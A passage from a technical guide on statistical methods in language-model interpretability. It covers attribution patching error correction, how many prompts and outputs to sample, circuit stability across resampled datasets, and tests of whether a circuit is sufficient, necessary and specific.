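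This guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that effects roughly add up. If a neuron has an effect of 0.10 and its interactions with all the others total −5, then *p* = 1% lowers the expected estimate to 0.05 and the bound may be too low. The second is that the measured effects are approximately normally distributed and not skewed. Suppose a neuron has an effect of 10 on one prompt pair in a hundred and none on the others, so its average effect is 0.10. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 runs containing the neuron uses such a pair, and the measurements would then contain no sign of the effect. Kramár and colleagues found the distributions acceptable on inspection, but note that a bootstrap test, which takes more computation, may be more reliable.

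In one test on the 12-billion-parameter model, AtP\* had ranked an important component too low, and the bound settled near that component's true effect after relatively few runs. In a test over many prompt pairs, where there was no large effect to find, the bound kept falling with more runs. In that test, the check also took much less compute than verifying the top 1,024 components on every pair.

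The check bounds only the effect of patching one component alone, so a component with a perfect backup passes it.

### What 256 random checks can rule out

A simpler check is to patch some of the remaining components individually and compare the results with the estimates. Suppose the researcher patches 256 randomly chosen neurons out of the 14,336 and finds no badly misjudged estimate, by whatever standard she set beforehand. If a share *q* of all the neurons were badly misjudged, the chance of this result would be about $(1-q)^{256}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

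$$q \approx \frac{3}{256} \approx 1.2\%$$

so up to 168 badly misjudged neurons are compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence. The same approximation gave the limit for method A in the profiler example. Medical researchers use it for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that observing none in a trial does not show that a treatment causes none.

This is reassuring for most of the layer, but a behaviour may depend on only a few neurons. If five neurons are badly misjudged, a random sample of 256 misses all of them 91% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the researcher would have to patch about 6,500 neurons, or 45% of the layer.

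The random sets in Kramár and colleagues' check cover much more, because each run patches more than a hundred neurons at once. In the example with 10,000 runs, every neuron is patched about 100 times. However, each measurement includes noise from the other neurons in the set, and the method assumes that effects add up.

### Using the sample to correct the rest

Random checks can do more than detect errors. If they show that the estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction, the researcher can correct the components she has not measured. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, developed a method called GUIDED-AP that does this in four steps for a single prompt:

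1. Sort the neurons in a layer by the size of their gradient estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch eight random neurons from each group, which gives a pilot sample of 64, and calculate each one's error, meaning the exact effect minus the estimate.
3. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest estimates outside the pilot.
4. Use the exact values for all 256 measured neurons, and add the median error of the pilot to every other estimate.

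The median is the single correction that minimises the average absolute error on the pilot, and a few extreme errors hardly affect it. For example, if five pilot errors are −0.04, −0.03, −0.03, −0.02 and +0.60, their median is −0.03 but their mean is about +0.10. Correcting by the mean would push most estimates in the wrong direction.

The pilot takes 64 measurements away from verification. Zhang and colleagues prove that the reduction in total error, compared with spending everything on verification, is

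$$\text{gain} = H - E - C$$

where *H* is the gain from the best possible common correction, *E* the loss from having to estimate that correction from a sample, and *C* the loss from giving up some verification. With invented numbers, suppose the estimated correction improves 10,000 estimates by 0.003 each, which makes *H* − *E* equal to 30. If each of the 64 verifications would have removed an error of 0.05, giving them up costs about 3, so the pilot is well worth its price.

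The following table shows how much GUIDED-AP reduced the mean absolute error, compared with using the same computing time to verify the largest estimates. Each figure is an average over three layers.

| Model | Neurons per layer | IOI | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
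| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The Gemma results come from 100 prompts per task, and the error decreased for at least 96 of them in each task. The IOI figure for Qwen3-32B comes from only ten prompts. On Gemma, the pilot's median gave 96% to 97% of the benefit of the best possible common correction.

Part of the benefit may be a numerical artefact. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same estimates against reference values computed with higher precision in the final step, the reductions on Gemma fell to between 10% and 23%. The pilot had probably fitted some rounding error that the original reference values also contained.

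The errors were also small to begin with. A separate comparison on 30 Gemma prompts per task added up the absolute errors of all neurons and divided the total by the sum of their absolute effects:

| Method | IOI | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 1.40% | 0.3 |
| Verifying the largest estimates | 1.29% | 1.73% | 0.91% | 1.3–2.6 |
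| Second-order correction in five steps, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 1.76% | 0.93% | 169–170 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 0.72% | 1.3–2.7 |
| Patching every neuron | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53–125 |

The five-step correction took longer on 256 neurons than exact patching took on all 14,336.

Whether GUIDED-AP saves time depends on how much accuracy the researcher needs. Verification alone needed 2,416 patches to bring the average error on IOI below 1%, and took 7.9 times as long as GUIDED-AP. On subject–verb agreement, 32 verified neurons were enough, so verification alone was faster. On factual completion, GUIDED-AP missed the target with an error of 1.20%.

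GUIDED-AP did not help find the most important neurons, because verification alone already identified nearly all of the top ten. Its correction adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate, so it doesn't change which of them is highest. If one important neuron has a badly wrong estimate, the correction leaves almost all of that error in place.

### Learning from the wrong components

The 64-measurement pilot reduced the error in all nine combinations of model and task that Zhang and colleagues tested. They also tried skipping the pilot and calculating the median error from the neurons they verified anyway, which were those with the 256 largest estimates. They then added this median to all the other estimates. With the same total number of measurements, this raised the error on every task for the two Qwen models. On Gemma, it raised the error by 93% on IOI and by 80% on subject–verb agreement,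 and lowered it by 3% on factual completion.

The verified neurons are a poor guide to the other neurons' errors because the researcher selected them for their large estimates, which can have large errors. Suppose their median error is −0.05, while the errors of the other 14,080 neurons are around −0.002. Adding −0.05 to the other neurons' estimates makes their typical error about 24 times as large.

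The details of the random sample mattered much less. On Gemma, drawing the pilot at random from the whole layer worked as well as drawing it from the eight groups. Pilots of 32 and 64 neurons gave similar results, and using 128 did not consistently improve them. But replacing the median with the mean cut the gain on IOI from 17.3% to 5.0%.

### Reusing measurements on later prompts

The same component often has a similar error on different prompts, so measurements on one set of prompts may help to correct another. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model and task, they made 1,600 exact measurements spread over 50 prompts. They calculated each head's mean error from these and added it to the head's average gradient estimate on 100 new prompts. Heads without measurements kept their original estimates. The error of the resulting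 averages changed as follows:

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Factual completion | −75% | −79% |
| Subject–verb agreement | −19% | −25% |
| IOI | +5% | +52% |

The reductions on factual completion are large, especially given that the method measured only 13% and 18% of the heads and made no exact measurements on the new prompts. The gains on subject–verb agreement were not statistically established.

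The 52% increase probably has the same cause as the failed correction in the previous test. On each of the 50 prompts, Zhang and colleagues measured the heads with the largest estimates first, so they measured a head's error mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, but the new average covers all prompts. For example, suppose a head's error is −0.40 on the fifth of prompts where its estimate is large, and +0.05 on the rest. Its mean error over all prompts is −0.04. If all the measurements come from the first group, the correction subtracts −0.40 and leaves a mean error of +0.36, nine times the size of the original.

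A correction reduces the error of an average only if it has the same sign as the true mean error and is less than twice its size. The correction of −0.40 has the right sign but is ten times too large.

Another version of the method supports this explanation. It used the curvature of the metric to estimate the error for every head on each of the 50 prompts, so it did not favour large estimates. It reduced the error on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by about 8%. On factual completion, it reduced the error by only 46%, since curvature captures only part of the error.

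Using the 1,600 measurements to estimate the heads' average effects directly gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using them to learn the gradient estimate's errors. A head's effect can vary a lot between prompts, but when the gradient estimate follows most of that variation, the remaining error varies less and is easier to learn from a few measurements.

Zhang and colleagues also used the measurements to predict which heads would have large errors on later prompts, so they could verify those heads instead of the ones with the largest estimates. Only the size of the error matters for this purpose, so a head whose error alternates between +0.3 and −0.3 is worth verifying on every prompt, even though its average correction would be zero.

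With 16 verified heads per prompt, the learned selection reduced the error on IOI by 12% in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On factual completion, it raised the error by about a fifth in both models, because the heads with the largest estimates already included most of those with the largest errors. These figures compare methods at equal total compute for a projected analysis of 10,000 prompts. On 100 prompts, ordinary verification always did better. Where correcting the averages helped, it made up for its extra compute after about 500 to 2,700 prompts, sooner than the learned selection did.

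### Dividing the budget

A researcher who only needs to name the most important components should use most of her exact measurements to verify the largest estimates. If missing a component would change her conclusion, she should also patch random sets of the remaining components, since a few hundred individual checks are unlikely to find one she missed.

A researcher who wants accurate effects for the whole layer should choose 32 to 64 components at random before verifying any. She can calculate the median error from half of them, then use the other half to test whether adding it to the estimates makes them more accurate. If the errors aren't mostly in one direction, the correction will do little and she can leave the estimates as they are.

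The components used to learn a correction must be representative of those it will be applied to. If the correction is to an average over prompts, the prompts must be representative too. The researcher should measure each head on randomly chosen prompts, including those where the head's estimate is small.

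## Choosing how many prompts and outputs to sample

A component's effect varies from prompt to prompt, so its average over a sample of prompts is uncertain even if the effect on each prompt is measured exactly. How many prompts a researcher needs depends on how much the effect varies and how small a difference she wants to detect. If the behaviour appears only in text that the model generates at random, she also has to decide how many outputs to sample.

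### Comparing two components

Suppose one head's average effect is 10% larger than another's. A researcher measures each head on its own random sample of *n* prompts, and both effects have standard deviation σ. The standard error of the difference is σ√(2/*n*). For a true difference *d* to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual criterion for significance at the 5% level, she needs

$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

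If the standard deviation is half the mean, σ is five times *d* and *n* is about 192. If the standard deviation equals the mean, *n* is about 768.

These numbers are minimums, because when the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured difference falls below that threshold half the time. To detect the difference 80% of the time, she has to replace 1.96 with 2.80, which raises the numbers to about 392 and 1,568.

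Measuring both heads on the same prompts changes the calculation, because a prompt on which one head matters a lot may also be one on which the other does. If the two effects have a correlation of ρ across prompts, the formula becomes

$$n = 2(1-\rho)\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

With σ at half the mean and a correlation of 0.8, about 38 prompts are enough. With no correlation, she still needs 192, even though she now measures both heads on each prompt. If one head tends to matter on prompts where the other doesn't, as a backup head might, the correlation is negative, and at −0.5 she needs 288. She doesn't have to know the correlation in practice, because she can subtract one head's effect from the other's on every prompt and use the standard deviation of the differences.

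Ranking all of a model's heads is harder than comparing two of them. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and even if no two heads really differed, about 500 pairs would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

### Exact and approximate effects

Méloux and colleagues often found that the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small had a standard deviation of about half the mean. They write in one passage that they computed exact effects only for IOI, but they also show results for the greater-than task and name both tasks in their list of limitations.

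On the same prompts, the standard deviation of edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates often exceeded their mean. The estimates were generally smaller than the exact effects and varied less in absolute terms, but more relative to their size. If the ratio of standard deviation to mean rises from one half to one, a researcher needs four times as many prompts for the same relative precision, and the extra prompts don't remove the bias of the gradient estimate.

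Méloux and colleagues describe this as a signal-to-noise ratio below 1, but that ratio applies to a single prompt. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 400 prompts gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, so large effects are still easy to identify.

The problem is the edges near the cutoff. Suppose a circuit has room for one more edge, and the two candidates have true effects of 0.50 and 0.45, each with a standard deviation of 0.50 across prompts. With a separate set of 100 prompts for each edge, the weaker one will rank higher 24% of the time. A circuit with many such close pairs will change almost every time someone repeats the analysis.

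### Redrawing the dataset

To see how much circuits change, Méloux and colleagues made 100 bootstrap datasets and ran the whole circuit search on each, using EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For example, two circuits of 20 edges each that share 15 have an overlap of 15/25, or 0.6. Méloux and colleagues also recorded the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which a circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

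They then repeated this with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. They did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts, on which the Llama circuits had the highest errors. The table therefore also gives averages over the five model–task combinations that have results for all three kinds of data.

| Data | Overlap, all results | Overlap, five shared combinations | Circuit error, all results | Circuit error, five shared combinations |
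|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual edges depend heavily on the sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion. A bootstrap imitates drawing new datasets of the same size, so the top two rows should be similar. The gap between them suggests that the datasets also differed in some other way, perhaps in size.

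The circuit errors support the same conclusion. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts. Most of the circuits from the original dataset had the same error rate before any redrawing, so the redrawing did not cause the high error. With new datasets, the rate was 22%. A circuit that disagrees with the model on most prompts is weak evidence about the model's mechanism, whether or not it is stable.

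Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. At an overlap of 0.8, two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their edges. The researchers stress that the threshold is tentative and needs wider discussion. Of their own eight bootstrap results, only the one for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small passes. Its overlap is 1.00, but the circuit has only one edge. The other seven results range from 0.33 to 0.69.

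Overlap also gives weak and strong edges equal weight, so a circuit with a stable core can fail the test. How often each edge appears is more informative. Méloux and colleagues counted edge appearances across 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, found with many different settings. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, 94 in at least 30% of the circuits, and 7 in over 80%.

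Settings can affect the resulting circuit as much as data can. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one configuration gave a greater-than circuit of 28 edges. Another, which combined scores across prompts by their median and used a different kind of patch, gave a circuit of 10 edges. The two circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086, yet their errors were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.20. Some of the disagreement between the circuits is legitimate, because a different patch measures a different quantity.

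The results also depend on the strength of the intervention. Méloux and colleagues made counterfactual inputs by adding noise to the embeddings at nine levels from 0.01 to 5, and the overlap between circuits varied most at around 0.2. They recommend reporting results over a range of noise levels.

A bootstrap takes little computing time if the researcher saves every component's effect on every prompt, because she can then redraw the prompts and recompute the averages without running the model again. She should repeat the whole selection on each redraw, including any cutoff. A search that removes edges one at a time takes more computing time, because each removal affects the next measurement, so the search has to start again for every redraw.

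### One mechanism or several

Different circuits can perform the same task. Makou and colleagues extracted three circuits for each word-frequency group, using new sequences each time, and their 75 circuits for a copying task worked across common and rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, their largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between two circuits from the same group and 0.366 between two from different groups. Repeating the extraction therefore changed the circuit almost as much as changing the frequency group did. Yet circuits performed about equally well on test data from another extraction in the same group, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

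They also tested whether the edges found for only one group helped mainly with that group. They started from the edges shared by all groups and added those found for only one. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the group the added edges came from and by 73 points on the others. Edges that handled only rare words, for example, should have helped much less with common words.

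A test that could never detect separate mechanisms would give the same result. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a token from the prompt or recalling one from a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

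This shows that their procedure can find two mechanisms when they are clearly separate. It could still miss smaller differences between the word groups. To have an 80% chance of being detected, an advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The procedure also kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so it couldn't detect a mechanism that used the same edges at different positions.

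Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions, or at least five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them.

In arithmetic, for example, the differences between inputs are probably real. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. He scored every edge of Gemma-2-2B on each type and calculated the rank correlations between the types' scores. Linking types with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced roughly five families, such as problems with operands of equal length and problems with a longer first operand.

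The model's accuracy differed between families too. Swapping the lengths of the two operands could change accuracy by more than 20%, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum. Sun infers that the model does not apply one general procedure for addition.

The number of families depends on the threshold, since at 0.4 all 64 types form a single family. The accuracy differences are stronger evidence because they don't depend on how he compared the circuits. In Makou and colleagues' study, by contrast, every model except the smallest copied with at least 92.9% accuracy in all word groups. But even a single procedure can fail more often on some inputs than on others. Running the circuit from one family on problems from another would test the claim more directly.

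Which prompt formats matter depends on the model. In GPT-2 small, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* found that IOI traces split cleanly by whether the recipient's name comes first or second, with no clear subdivision by template. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used another method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a Llama model, and found that both name orders fell into the same cluster, while passive sentences mostly formed their own. In the Qwen model, prompts with three people also formed a separate cluster, but prompts with added filler text did not. A researcher should therefore sample each format separately and report its average before combining formats.

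### Sentences built from templates

Template sentences are easy to generate in any number but differ from one another in only a few ways. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) lists the usual IOI templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". It lists eight options for [OBJECT], from "ring" to "snack".

Sentences from one template tend to give similar effects, so each new one adds less information than an independent sentence would. If every template supplies *m* sentences and a share *r* of the variance lies between templates, then *n* sentences are worth only

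$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. Suppose a researcher generates 1,500 sentences from 15 templates, 100 from each, and *r* is 0.3. They are worth about 49 independent sentences. Adding more names and objects can never raise this above 15/0.3, or 50, so she needs more templates.

An ordinary bootstrap treats all 1,500 sentences as independent, which makes the standard error about 5.5 times too small. She should resample whole templates instead. If her claim is only about these 15 templates, the ordinary bootstrap is correct.

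Testing on new sentence frames is a more direct check. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) tested its IOI results on 27 held-out frames with 40 new names, as well as on the 15 standard templates.

Rare cases need far larger samples. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) used 60,000 IOI prompts to examine whether circuits explain a model's mistakes. The model chose the wrong name on only 640 prompts (about 1.1%). At that rate, collecting 192 mistakes would take 18,000 prompts. The paper also kept each pair of names entirely in either the training or the validation set, so that validation results could not depend on pairs from the training set.

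### Describing a neuron from its strongest activations

Researchers often work out what a neuron responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how this can mislead. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer were about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events or opening dates. In novels, the top sentences suggested a third pattern.

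Bolukbasi and colleagues then examined 25 randomly chosen neurons. For each neuron, two annotators looked at the top ten sentences and at random sentences, without knowing which was which. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random directions in the activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did.

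This happens partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also covers its own region of the space, so the top sentences come from a different region in each dataset.

A larger dataset does not solve this. The top ten Quora sentences are 0.006% of the 164,246 in the dataset, and the top ten from a dataset twice that size would be even less typical. To learn how a neuron behaves in general, a researcher also has to look at moderate activations and at inputs that leave the neuron inactive.

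Evaluations that use only top inputs have a similar weakness. If a neuron responds only to dogs and someone describes it as an animal neuron, the description looks perfect because every top image contains an animal, even though most animals don't activate the neuron. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead used the correlation between the neuron's activation and the concept's presence over all images in a dataset. Asking three people about every image would have cost about $600 for each neuron and description, so the study had to estimate the correlation from a sample.

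A uniform sample works badly for rare concepts. If one image in 200 shows a lizard, a random sample of 100 contains no lizard 61% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore deliberately oversampled informative images and corrected for this afterwards:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the standardised activation on image *i*, $\bar c_i$ the standardised label for whether the concept is present, $p_i$ the image's probability in a uniform sample and $q_i$ its probability in the actual one. An image ten times as likely to be sampled counts one tenth as much. They set $q_i$ using an image–text model that predicts which images show the concept. This took about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same accuracy. They tested the method on neurons of an image classifier, using concepts with known labels, so vaguer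 concepts may be harder.

Language models now write many such descriptions, usually of features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express a layer's activations as a small number of active features. One model writes a description from example texts, and another scores how well the description predicts the feature's activations. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated this process with different random draws of examples for about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

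For scores based on predicting each token's activation, stable differences between features were estimated to account for almost none of the variance in both models when the draw changed. When only the wording of the descriptions changed, they accounted for 86% and 93%. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another no more than expected by chance, although the average score over all features was fairly stable. An average over many features can therefore be reliable even when a single draw is useless for choosing individual features to study.

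*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave the model writing each feature's description a broader set of examples: up to ten of the strongest activations and five from each quartile of the nonzero ones. The evaluation used different articles, with up to 50 activating and 50 inactive examples. Even a balanced sample can't include concepts missing from its source dataset. *FADE* (2025) found that some descriptions had gaps because the dataset used to produce them omitted certain concepts, such as line breaks.

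### Sampling outputs

If the behaviour metric is a rate, such as how often a model refuses a request or inserts a bug into code, the researcher has to estimate it from random outputs. Suppose the normal rate is 5%, and she wants an 80% chance of detecting that a patch has raised it to 10%. The number of outputs she needs with the patch, and again without it, is

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = 7.84\times\frac{0.0475+0.09}{0.0025} \approx 430$$

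The same unpatched outputs can serve as the baseline for every component, but each component needs its own 430 patched outputs. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small therefore takes about 62,000 patched outputs.

Testing 144 heads at the 5% level would also produce about seven false positives if none had an effect. A stricter threshold that keeps the chance of any false positive below 5% raises the number of outputs needed to about 1,070 per head, or 155,000 in total. At 1,000 tokens per output, detecting a doubling of the rate would take 155 million tokens.

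The researcher also has to decide how to divide the outputs among prompts. Suppose the behaviour never occurs on half of the prompts and occurs 20% of the time on the rest, for an average of 10%. If she takes one output from each of 430 random prompts, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. If she takes 43 outputs from each of ten random prompts, it is 3.4 points, because a sample of ten may easily include too many prompts of one kind. She should therefore use as many prompts as possible to estimate an average rate, but take all the outputs from a single prompt if she wants to explain the behaviour on that prompt.

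### Scoring a fixed response

A researcher can avoid this sampling by choosing one response and measuring how a patch changes its log-probability. The log-probability of a response *y* to a prompt *x* is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The model can score all the tokens in one forward pass, whereas generating text takes a separate step for each token. The resulting score has no sampling error, and it has a gradient, so attribution patching works with it too.

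But the log-probability of one exact response can change when the behaviour does not. If a patch makes "I can't help with that" less likely and "Sorry, I'm unable to assist" more likely, the log-probability of the first response falls while the refusal rate stays the same. Summing over a long response can also hide which tokens the effect comes from. A drop of 0.01 on each of 200 tokens lowers the total by 2, as does a drop of 2 on the single token that decides whether the model refuses.

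There is also a method between scoring and regenerating. The researcher samples outputs from the unpatched model once, checks which ones show the behaviour, and scores all of them again with each patch. She then estimates the patched rate by weighting each output:

$$\hat p_{\text{patched}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,\frac{P_{\text{patched}}(y_i \mid x_i)}{P_{\text{normal}}(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

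where $b_i$ is 1 if output *i* shows the behaviour and 0 if not. This is the same correction that Oikarinen and colleagues applied to images, and it measures the rate itself without generating new text for every component.

Reweighting existing outputs works only if the patch changes their probabilities slightly or the outputs are short. If the logarithm of the weight is roughly normal with standard deviation *s*, *n* outputs have an effective sample size of only about $n\,e^{-s^2}$. Suppose a patch changes each token's log-probability by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. For 430 outputs, the effective sample size is about 390 if each output has 10 tokens and 160 if each has 100. At 1,000 tokens it is less than one, because a handful of outputs carry almost all the weight. For long outputs, the researcher has to regenerate the text with the patch applied.

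### Long outputs and reasoning

When a model reasons for several pages before it answers, a small early change can alter everything after it. Work on these long outputs, including *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches*, has mostly tried to identify which sentence matters.

The simplest test is to remove a sentence, let the model continue many times from that point, and check whether the answers change. The model often writes much the same sentence again, so the answers hardly change even if the original was essential. *Thought Anchors* found that this varies by kind of sentence, as the model usually replaced a calculation with another calculation but often replaced a plan or a recalled fact with a different kind of sentence. Because similar replacements can hide a sentence's effect, both papers calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence only from replacements that differ in meaning from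 the original.

This filter leaves fewer samples for sentences that the model tends to repeat. If 80 of 100 replacements repeat the original, only 20 are left. An estimated divergence can't be negative, so it comes out above zero even when the sentence has no effect. With five possible answers and 100 continuations on each side, chance alone produces a divergence of about 0.04. With 20 on one side, it produces about 0.12, so a sentence that the model often repeats can look three times as important as one it rarely repeats, even when neither matters. A researcher can estimate this background level by randomly splitting continuations from the same sentence into groups of those sizes and calculating the divergence between them.

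*Thought Branches* reports that models often restate a removed idea later in the text. It therefore counts how many interventions it takes before the idea stops reappearing, and also measures importance using only texts from which the idea is completely absent. The second measure gives a better estimate of what the idea contributes, but it requires many more continuations.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that different measures of a step's importance can disagree. A strong model evaluating a logical expression may reach the right answer from any point in its reasoning, so no step looks necessary even if each is part of a valid derivation. Because problems that the model always solves provide little information, the paper favours problems at the edge of the model's ability. It also uses more continuations per step than earlier work that needed only rough scores for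 training. With 100 continuations per step and success rates near 50%, two steps' rates have to differ by about 14 percentage points for the difference to exceed 1.96 standard errors.

Applying this to internal components multiplies the work again. For one prompt, sampling 100 continuations for each of 150 sentences in a reasoning text takes 15,000 continuations, and repeating that for 144 heads takes more than two million. A researcher can reduce this by first finding the few sentences that change the answer, then patching heads only while the model writes those sentences. She can then measure how patching changes the probability of a few decisive tokens in each sentence, without sampling. This finds heads that affect the answer through those sentences, but misses any that act later, for example by bringing the same idea back.

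## Testing whether the components found are the causes

Researchers who have accurately measured every component's effect usually call the components with the largest effects a circuit. This implies that those components produce the behaviour together. The measurements don't test that claim, because each was made by changing a single component while all the others kept working.

In a hypothetical network, a behaviour occurs exactly when component A and at least one of B and C work. Ablating A alone stops the behaviour, while ablating only B or only C has no effect. A network in which A produces the behaviour by itself would give the same three results. A circuit built from the components whose individual ablation has an effect would contain only A, which cannot produce the behaviour alone in the first network.

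Testing a circuit as a whole requires ablating sets of components. Ablating everything outside the circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and ablating the circuit itself tests whether it is necessary.

| Circuit | Does the behaviour occur with only the circuit working? | Does it occur with only the circuit ablated? |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| B | No | Yes |
| B and C | No | No |
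| A and B | Yes | No |
| A and C | Yes | No |
| A, B and C | Yes | No |

B and C together are necessary but not sufficient. The last three circuits pass both tests, but they imply different conclusions about which components matter.

### Measuring sufficiency and necessity

Real networks rarely give a plain yes or no, so researchers measure sufficiency as faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it as

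$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(N)$ is the metric for the full network, $m(\emptyset)$ the metric with every component ablated, and $m(C)$ the metric with only the circuit working. This is the normalised patching score applied to a whole circuit. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in IOI.

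Necessity needs a comparison, because ablating any large set of components damages a network. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore also ablate a random set of the same size from outside the circuit, with the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. They define

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

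If the model is right 90% of the time when intact, 75% without the random set, and 30% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5.

A circuit should also work on inputs that were not used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit found from photographs of crocodiles on land, which may do badly on crocodiles in water. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set with names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

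### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can pass all these tests and still reveal little about the behaviour. If component A in the invented network reads the input for every task, ablating A and B stops this behaviour along with everything else the network does. A researcher can detect this only by also ablating the circuits of other tasks.

Li and Subramani did this for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, simple questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they scored the components on 1,000 examples with EAP-IG and, separately, with RelP. The top 10% of components on each example formed that example's circuit, and the components in at least half of the example circuits formed the task's circuit. They ablated the task circuits by setting their activations to zero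 and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. They ran the procedure once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components, and once with individual neurons.

In the following table, *reuse* is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The *specificity gap* is the loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

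| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG / RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG / RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, percentage points | 0.7 / 5.4 | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their task. With EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but they contained only a small part of what mattered on any one example.

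The low specificity comes largely from overlap between the circuits for different tasks. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, so changing the attribution method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

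Zero ablation might make circuits look less specific than they are, because it also removes information that both inputs of a pair share. But Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

Most task circuits passed the necessity test against random sets. The Boolean logic circuits failed it at both levels, even though the circuit of heads and MLP blocks showed high reuse. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy unchanged.

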